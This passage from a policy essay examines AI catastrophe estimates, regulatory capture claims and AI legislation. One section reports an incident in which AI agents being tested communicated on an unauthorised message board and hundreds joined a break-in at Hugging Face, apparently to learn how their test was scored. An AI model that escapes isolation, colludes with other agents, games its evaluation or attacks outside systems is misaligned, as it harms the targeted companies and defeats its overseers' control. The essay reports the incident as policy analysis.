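*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, another grantee, uses a more explicit model and produces figures of similar size. The model assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 deaths a year on average. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which would be a disaster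 but far short of extinction.

Such estimates are probably more useful for comparing policies than for measuring the danger. The experts in the institute's 2025 study thought that if AI let half of non-experts make influenza, the yearly risk would be 1.25%. They thought better protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would reduce it to 0.4%. Even if both figures are ten times too high, the two safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk.

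### Asking the people who build AI

For AI there are no past attacks to extrapolate from, so nearly every estimate is somebody's judgment. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. AI Impacts, a small research group that Open Philanthropy has supported, ran the survey.

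In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents considered only cases where this happens because people fail to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers outside effective altruism take the danger seriously, but the 5% figure should not be trusted to within a factor of two.

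Insiders often give higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. Axios adds that people inside a laboratory can use "10%" to mean that they are enormously uncertain, whereas a passenger told that an aeroplane had a 10% chance of crashing would get off.

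Breaking such judgments into steps can make them easier to inspect. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, did this for the danger from AI, and Hadshar lists his steps. He gave a 65% chance that capable AI agents would become possible by 2070 and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe agents would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seemed attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some agents would then seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives about 14%. Further steps bring the chance of an existential catastrophe down to 5%.

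Readers can now argue about one step at a time, which is an advantage, but small changes to the figures can greatly change the result. Lowering each of the four figures by ten percentage points turns 14% into 6%, and raising each by ten turns it into 25%. Hadshar also lists Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% for extinction by 2120, which is one ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's 5%.

### Are such numbers fit for policy?

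The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the estimates are not well founded enough to guide governments. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can accept without sharing a forecaster's intuitions. An insurer can justify a premium from thousands of past car accidents, and an astronomer can justify the odds of an asteroid strike partly from physics, but a forecast of extinction by AI has neither past cases nor a tested theory behind it.

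A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. If nothing happens for decades, someone who says 1% and someone who says 0.01% will look equally accurate. The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since accuracy on short-run questions was not associated with any particular view of extinction risk.

Their argument is weaker against the biological estimates. Past pandemics, laboratory leaks and attacks give at least a starting point for estimating the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. Probabilities are also hard to avoid altogether, because a legislature that does nothing about a danger has acted as though the danger were small, even if nobody wrote down a number. It can still require safety reports without deciding whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, but it would need a better estimate to justify banning open-weight models.

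In his reply to Politico in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Alexander Berger defended Open Philanthropy by arguing that data on potential catastrophes are bound to be scarce "because they haven't happened yet". He recalled that people had derided the organisation's pandemic work as speculative, and that when COVID emerged, its staff wished they had done more sooner.

Berger is right that waiting for data would mean waiting for the disaster. A funder can't be blamed for lacking a good estimate when data is so scarce, but the scarcity is no reason to believe a high one. COVID supports his case for preparing for pandemics, which had killed millions before and were always going to do so again. It is much weaker evidence that an engineered virus could end humanity, and no evidence for the claim about AI. The risk of ordinary pandemics made funding vaccines and disease surveillance a sensible bet, and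 Open Philanthropy could have defended it without mentioning extinction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The debate about AI lacked a serious real-world failure until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The test measured the agents' computer-security skills, and they were supposed to have no contact with the outside. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

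Some of the scrutiny of the agents' behaviour came from the network that critics distrust. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. METR, the other group, relies on the AI companies for access to their models. Either group could have made the agents' behaviour sound more purposeful than it was. But they could hardly have invented the break-in, because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it themselves.

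The agents in this incident were pursuing a narrow goal and treated a company's defences as an obstacle, which apparently required no ill intent. This counters one argument that sceptics made in the 2022 tournament, that AI systems won't have ill intent, and it is close to the kind of accident Karnofsky described in 2016. The incident also makes a plan that relies on keeping agents isolated look weaker.

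The break-in should change the estimates less than the headlines suggested. If it persuades someone to raise Carlsmith's figure for the difficulty of building safe agents from 40% to 60%, the 14% becomes 20%. Someone who had thought such behaviour nearly impossible should revise their estimate by much more. But nobody died, people regained control, and a break-in at one company is at least as far from the end of humanity as a nerve-gas attack is from five billion deaths.

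Politicians' views shifted further. In late 2023, a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute pressed Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to restrict open AI models. Lieu was noncommittal and told Politico he wasn't sure the great dangers were real. Two days after the disclosure in July 2026, he introduced a bill to require a way of shutting AI systems down, and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". Wang sees what followed as a coordinated campaign, including an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed and two non-profits with effective altruist ties helped to organise. Those ties may well have made the response faster. But well-funded campaigners had been warning Lieu for years, and he wrote the bill after the agents broke in.

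## Does talk of catastrophe serve the AI companies?

Critics of effective altruist funding suggest that AI companies profit from fears of catastrophe. This seems strange, because Ted Lieu's bill, which is based on those fears, would put a new duty on the companies. The critics have two arguments, which they often conflate. One is regulatory capture, in which large AI companies use the fear of catastrophe to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The other is that warnings of catastrophe advertise the companies' products, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful.

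Warnings about AI can lead to regulatory capture only if a law passes, but they can work as advertising without one, and probably work better that way. A company that warns about AI and then opposes a bill to regulate it may be advertising, but it isn't seeking capture through that bill. If it supports the bill instead, it may want capture or may simply believe its own warnings, and the best clue is whom the bill would burden.

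### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated the capture argument with an example from the American South. Baptists there campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The bootleggers profited from the Baptists' moral case without the two groups ever having to meet, and the Baptists could be entirely sincere.

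Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, applied the bootlegger argument to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. A month earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Andreessen's bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel, protected from competition by start-ups and free software. He thought that people who received salaries or grants to spread alarm about AI were probably bootleggers too. He could easily have applied that description to Open Philanthropy's grantees.

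Suppose that following a rule costs any company $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. Licences and reporting duties both weigh more on smaller companies in this way, though reporting usually costs much less.

A law that limits open-weight models can hurt small companies it doesn't mention. If Meta stopped releasing its free models, a start-up that builds its product on one would have to rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Exempting small companies wouldn't prevent this, because the law would still bind Meta.

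In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had just backed exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply is a fairly good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but the exemption would not cover a smaller rival with $600 million in revenue.

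The image also fits the other side. Andreessen argues from principle that innovation should be free from restrictive rules, and his firm makes money if it is. If a financial interest discredits an argument about AI rules, it discredits his too.

### Does danger sell?

The advertising argument goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Headlines described a system too dangerous to release, and OpenAI got far more attention than a slightly better text generator would normally attract. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

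Some financial analysts think that fear still helps AI companies. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* describes their reasoning in the run-up to Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. They argue that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments that once had a choice about buying it will need it to defend themselves. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said of the attention Anthropic's warnings were getting.

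Others quoted in the article were less sure. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in the company. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P said the end of civilisation didn't generally come up in meetings.

A subtler version of the argument is that the remedies AI companies propose also serve them. Fortune (2026) observed in January that Amodei's proposals for surviving advanced AI matched Anthropic's brand. He repeatedly cited the "constitution" that Anthropic had written for its Claude models, a document that sets Claude apart from its competitors. Fortune added that he could still be sincere. A company that markets its AI as safe does gain if customers worry about unsafe AI.

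The heads of the companies that sell the most AI have, on the whole, not spread fear of it, though they would have the most reason to if fear increased sales. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven during the two years after ChatGPT appeared, when Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Elon Musk is the main exception among the heads of the largest companies.

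At least one technology executive also seems to have privately seen warnings about AI as a risk to his company rather than as good publicity. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very popular product, he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct. His 2024 essay on the coming age of AI doesn't mention extinction. The early warnings may well have helped attract idealistic researchers and donors, including Open Philanthropy. They apparently became less useful once OpenAI had customers and regulators to reassure, though Altman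 may also have changed his mind.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei tells his own industry that it is wrong to think AI needs "better marketing". His complaint would make no sense if his competitors thought that frightening people was good for business. Warnings have also brought Anthropic trouble with the government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fear of cyberattacks led an administration opposed to regulation to improvise rules twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's.

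The advertising argument probably explains some of the tone of company announcements, but not why anyone outside the companies believes the warnings, or why Open Philanthropy began funding work on the subject when there was hardly anything to sell.

### The ties, with dates

What makes capture plausible to many critics is that the funders and the companies know each other so well.

| Date | Tie | What happened next |
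|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy recommends $30 million for OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky joins its board | Karnofsky left the board in 2021 |
| Early 2021 | Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invest in Anthropic's first funding round | Moskovitz moved his stake to charity in 2025 |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invest about $500 million in Anthropic | The bankrupt estate sold the shares in 2024 |
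| 2023 | Jason Matheny sits on the trust that oversees Anthropic | He left in December 2023 |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic's staff | A reference page still listed him with Coefficient Giving's leaders in March 2026 |

When Open Philanthropy announced the $30 million grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so the grant bought no shares. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and the board seat gave it a say in how OpenAI handled safety.

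The grant's influence over OpenAI didn't last. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019. Helen Toner of CSET, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 Toner, Tasha McCauley and two other directors dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. If the grant was meant to give people worried about catastrophe some control over OpenAI, they lost it when they tried to use it, and that attempt is very hard to describe as a service to the company.

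Matheny's tie to Anthropic matters more for policy because of its timing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic announced the trust's members, including Matheny, on September 19, 2023, the same day that Jeff Alstott of RAND gave the Senate his recommendations. RAND was helping the White House with its executive order that autumn, so Matheny, as RAND's president, had a formal role at a company that the order would regulate. He left the trust in December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Senator Cruz, in a September 2024 letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee, described him as still a member. The correct dates would have made the letter stronger, because the real problem was that Matheny served on the trust while RAND was working on the order.

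Matheny remains in touch with the company. Amodei thanks him for comments on drafts of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, along with Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy before running the FTX Future Fund. Reading a friend's draft isn't improper, but the essay calls for a federal law, and RAND advises the federal government.

Karnofsky's position is the least satisfactory. The entry *Coefficient Giving*, in a copy from March 2026, lists him with Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Alexander Berger more than a year after he went to work for Anthropic. Such lists are often out of date, but if this one was correct, an Anthropic employee married to the company's president still had a role at the largest funder of research into whether companies like Anthropic are safe. Coefficient Giving could resolve this by publishing which decisions he takes no part in.

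Moskovitz moved his shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. He can no longer personally profit from a rule that helps Anthropic, but his charity will have more to give away if the shares rise. Anthropic's value has grown several times over since 2025, so if the charity kept the shares, they are probably worth well over a billion dollars now.

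### Grants that rise and fall with AI shares

A much larger tie is forming between AI safety grants and AI fortunes. Berger told Semafor in the late summer of 2026 that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, American philanthropy might gain around $40 billion a year. He was relying on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion. Berger compared the annual sum to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than 10% of American giving. He said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient Giving, because the individual donors will decide for themselves.

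Of the two companies, only Anthropic has listed. It began trading on November 19, 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion. Employees could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), so some of the money is already available to donate.

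OpenAI has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027 and wants to raise up to $20 billion privately in the meantime, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. The $40 billion a year is therefore still a projection, and about half of the wealth behind it has no public price.

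If even 5% of this money went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to it in 2026.

It would also be an unusually volatile source of money. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the shares sold for $83, rose as high as $114.99 on the first day and were at about $95 by mid-afternoon. A grant budget based on the day's high would have lost about a sixth of its value within hours.

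Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A serious accident would probably lower the companies' share prices, so money to investigate accidents would shrink just when it was needed. Strict regulation might lower them too, in which case an organisation that successfully campaigned for it would reduce its own future income.

It would be odd for a junior researcher at a think tank to reason like this, since no single report has much effect on a trillion-dollar company. The danger is more in how donors choose which groups to fund. An Anthropic employee with $50 million to give may sincerely prefer groups that test models to groups that want to stop building them. Over time, the groups that test models would grow and the others would not, even if nobody ordered a grantee to keep quiet.

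Listing makes it easier for charities to sell shares that are often hard to sell while private, and to buy something unrelated to AI. Donors who do this quickly would remove most of the financial conflict, but the friendships would remain. Coefficient Giving could also turn to donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, though those other donors supplied only about a fifth of its money in 2025.

Berger says that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, openly controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it.

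### Who backed which bill?

Laws are a better test than friendships of whether talk of catastrophe serves the AI companies. If the big companies wanted regulation to protect them from rivals, we would expect them to have supported the bills prompted by concern about catastrophic risk, and we would expect those bills to have placed heavy burdens on small firms.

| Measure | Whom it covered | Company support | Company opposition | Outcome |
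|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Main duties only for developers of such large models with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | At first, developers that spent over $100 million on training; later, much the same as SB 53 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by the time of signing | Industry groups and investors | Law, in a weaker form |
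| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, Congress, 2025 | States, which could not have enforced most AI laws | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Anthropic | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |

The clearest case of the funders' network and most of the companies taking opposite sides was SB 1047, a California bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Fifteen months after its chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing system, OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California.

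Anthropic's part was more ambiguous. In July 2024 it asked for changes to the bill so that the state would punish companies mainly after a disaster instead of policing their safety plans beforehand, and would not create a proposed new regulator. Legislators accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain, and in 2026 he still described his feelings as mixed. A company seeking regulatory capture would hardly have asked to weaken rules that could keep out competitors, but it might have wanted to be seen supporting a safety law that placed little burden on it.

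When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one of his reasons was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This implied that the bill was too lenient on small companies. The investors' complaint about free models was more serious. The bill could have held Meta responsible for harm done with certain altered versions of its open-weight models, which might have led Meta to release fewer of them. But Meta also opposed the bill, so a large company was on the same side as the start-ups.

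SB 53 required much less. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI urged him to treat companies that already followed federal or European rules as complying with the state's, which would have made the law nearly redundant for OpenAI. A $1 million fine is trivial for either company, and Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so its support for this law is weak evidence that it would accept a burdensome one.

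New York legislators passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act. Their version would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that it was too broad and could endanger smaller companies, whereas a company seeking a monopoly would be expected to welcome that effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, with fines of $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. Amodei now lists it among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

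The fight in Congress over state laws split the companies most sharply. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state rules. Large technology companies then lobbied for the ten-year ban on state AI laws, while Amodei argued against it in The New York Times. That December, Trump renewed the effort by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A single weak federal rule that replaced all state laws would suit big companies, but it would also suit small ones, which can least afford the legal costs of complying with fifty states' laws. The economics of regulatory capture therefore don't give a clear prediction here.

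Amodei's newer proposal deserves more suspicion than any of these laws. In June 2026 he called for outside testing of every model above a certain threshold of computing power, with government authority to block a release. He based the proposal on aviation regulation, and two companies dominate the market for large airliners. The cost of developing an aeroplane explains much of that, but certification doesn't make entry easier. Whether testing would protect Anthropic from competition depends mostly on how high the threshold is and who pays the tester.

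### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture when it asks for regulation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the idea or its direction.

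There had been signs of this in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the employees who signed the open letter asking Washington to build tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they wanted the government involved because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. Each company may therefore keep racing the others even if it would prefer a general slowdown.

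An agreement among competitors to hold back their products also resembles a cartel. Who would benefit depends on the agreement's design. If every company slowed by the same proportion, Anthropic, which was leading, would stay ahead. A limit on the most capable models would instead stop the leader and let the others catch up. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

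Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The test is fair, except that a company caught in the trap Axios described would fail it even if it were sincere.

Altman appeared to accept a cost when he told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). EconoTimes later reported disappointing demand from private investors, which suggests that the delay may also have been convenient.

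Anthropic went ahead with its listing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. He added in the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern was evidently not great enough to delay the IPO. This is a stronger criticism than a charge of hypocrisy, because AI companies spend much of what they raise on computing power, and $81 billion buys a lot of it. Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison of outside monitors such as METR with bank regulators. Banks obey their regulators because the government can punish them, and METR can't punish anyone. Berger, whom Karpf might expect to disagree, made a similar point about AI companies, telling Semafor that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

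In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. He recalled working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. That history makes him more believable about his motives, but it has no bearing on whether a rule he proposes would also protect Anthropic. In Yandle's example, Baptists sincerely supported bans on Sunday liquor sales that also benefited bootleggers.

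### Anthropic, its rivals and their suppliers

The capture charge is most plausible for Anthropic. It has the closest ties to the funders, it sells itself as the careful company, and it supported rules that require roughly what it already does. It also wants tighter limits on selling chips to China, which would hold back some of its competitors while hurting it very little. Anthropic would support nearly the same policies whether it acted from sincere belief or self-interest, so its record so far can't show which motivates it. The charge would look weak if Anthropic, while ahead, spent money to pass a rule that stopped the leading company and spared those behind it.

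Regulatory capture poorly explains how OpenAI, Google and Meta behaved before 2026. They had several chances to back laws that covered few companies besides themselves, but they mostly tried to block or weaken them. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In September 2026 the companies supported a slower pace, which was a real change, but they did so when Congress was threatening harsher rules, and their support has not yet been tested by a bill that includes penalties.

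Investors and chipmakers have the clearest financial interest, and it conflicts with the funders' aims. Nvidia earns more when more companies train more models, in China as well as America. Huang has said he disagrees with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia still agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic, and both lobbied for the ban on state AI laws even though Anthropic opposed the ban. All three companies evidently expected to make money from Anthropic whether or not it got the regulation it wanted.

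## Does it draw attention away from harms already happening?

Talk of catastrophe could do damage even if no company profits from it, by drawing attention away from people AI is already harming. The journal Nature made this complaint in a June 2023 editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

People who make the complaint rarely say whose attention they mean. They could mean that the public worries less about harms such as discrimination or fraud, that journalists and legislators spend less time on them, or that money and researchers go elsewhere. An experiment can show whether frightening headlines distract the public, but not what a committee would otherwise have debated or where a grant would have gone.

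### AlgorithmWatch and the AI Act

The boldest version of the claim comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives are doing something new by talking up a future threat so that current harms look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control that threat.

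As evidence, Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events. He writes that official documents from before 2023 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a public warning about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules in the United States. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

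He is nearly right about the change in language. The 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* did describe a future with humans "extinct at worst", but concluded that such fears "should have little impact on current policy". By 2023, officials were citing those fears in major speeches.

Von der Leyen's (2023) speech supports Kayser-Bril much less. She also urged the European Parliament to adopt the AI Act "as soon as possible" and wanted companies to follow its principles voluntarily before it came into force, which is hard to read as a plan to replace the law. Kayser-Bril also credits the extinction warning to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published it. If the warning did distract European officials, the funders' network deserves more of the blame than he gives it.

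The law's history, mostly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, is as follows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, without a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT |
| September 2023 | Von der Leyen quotes the extinction warning |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy ask for self-regulation of general-purpose models, and the Commission offers weaker rules |
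| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, including a chapter on these models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | The chapter on general-purpose models starts to apply |
| June 2026 | The EU delays the rules for "high-risk" systems and bans AI tools for making sexual deepfakes |

A few months after the speech, there was a retreat. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the three governments were under pressure from their domestic AI companies, and that the Commission's compromise kept stricter duties for stronger models but weakened regulation overall. But this fight was over general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, which are the kind that most worries people who fear catastrophe. If the industry had warned of extinction to avoid rules on present harms, it is odd that its next big campaign in Brussels opposed rules on the models it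 had called dangerous.

The 2026 delay fits his theory better. High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, so rules on present harms were delayed while the chapter on general-purpose models stayed in force. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as lifts has until August 2028. But the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites competitiveness and simpler rules, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its researchers keep up to date, adds that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. None of these official reasons has anything to do with extinction. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also disputes that the EU conceded much, complaining from the opposite side that the Act overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

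### Where present harms did lose their place

Kayser-Bril could have made a better case from the code of practice that tells companies how to comply with the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The second draft separated "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", such as threats to fundamental rights. The next draft kept the split, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, protested. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the drafters had made it optional to consider discrimination and privacy, even though the Act gives both as examples of risk. A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), objected that the drafters had also downgraded the risk of child sexual abuse material.

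The final code, from July 2025, has a safety chapter that applies only to companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks. Signatories must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination isn't on the compulsory list.

The displacement here is written into the text, but its cause is less clear. CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk counts only if it comes from a model's unusually high capabilities. Less capable models can discriminate too, so this reading excludes discrimination. The drafters may also have expected the high-risk rules to cover it, in which case the 2026 delay opened an unplanned gap of at least sixteen months.

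When Rishi Sunak's government set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", Fortune (2025) reported. The change plainly moved attention away from present harms, though crime stayed in the remit. But the announcement came in the same week that the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive caution about AI at a summit in Paris. A British government that wanted good relations with Trump had a reason to drop bias regardless of its views on extinction.

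### What Congress heard, and what became law

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu wondered why technology-funded groups kept warning him about catastrophe when very few asked him to regulate facial recognition because of its bias, as he told Politico in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. His account is good evidence of what lobbyists said to him, but it doesn't show that they kept others from being heard. He had introduced a bill to limit police use of facial recognition in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it had made no progress.

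Other members of Congress resisted shifting the discussion to existential risks. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, told a House hearing that dramatic existential risks were "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about such risks too, but that AI was already sorting people's résumés.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the effective altruists, replied that Washington can and should deal with both kinds of risk. That is true in principle, and Biden's executive order addressed both. But Hammond also called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from efforts to regulate AI, which weakens his argument, because people who think one of two problems is mostly invented will not give it equal time.

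The laws that passed are a better guide than the hearings. These are some of the best known.

| Law | Year | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | 2024 | AI imitations of a person's voice |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | 2024 | Discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | 2024 | Discrimination in employment |
| US Congress, Take It Down Act | 2025 | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes |
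| California, SB 243 | 2025 | Companion chatbots, suicide and children |
| California, SB 53 | 2025 | Catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | 2025 | Catastrophic risk |

Most AI legislation deals with present harms. In California, the most striking case, Governor Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. Many of the 17 concerned deepfakes and other current problems, so funding for work on catastrophic risk did not keep the state's legislators from acting on present harms.

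Legislators have acted on some present harms more than others. Both parties will vote for bills against sexual deepfakes and chatbots that talk to suicidal teenagers, which have identifiable victims. Efforts against discrimination, the harm that critics in Washington mention most, have had less success. Colorado passed the broadest American law to address it, but legislators postponed the law in 2025 because businesses objected to the cost. It is impossible to know whether more bills would have passed without the warnings of extinction, but opponents of the bills that failed had much more obvious motives than longtermism.

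### Do frightening headlines make people care less?

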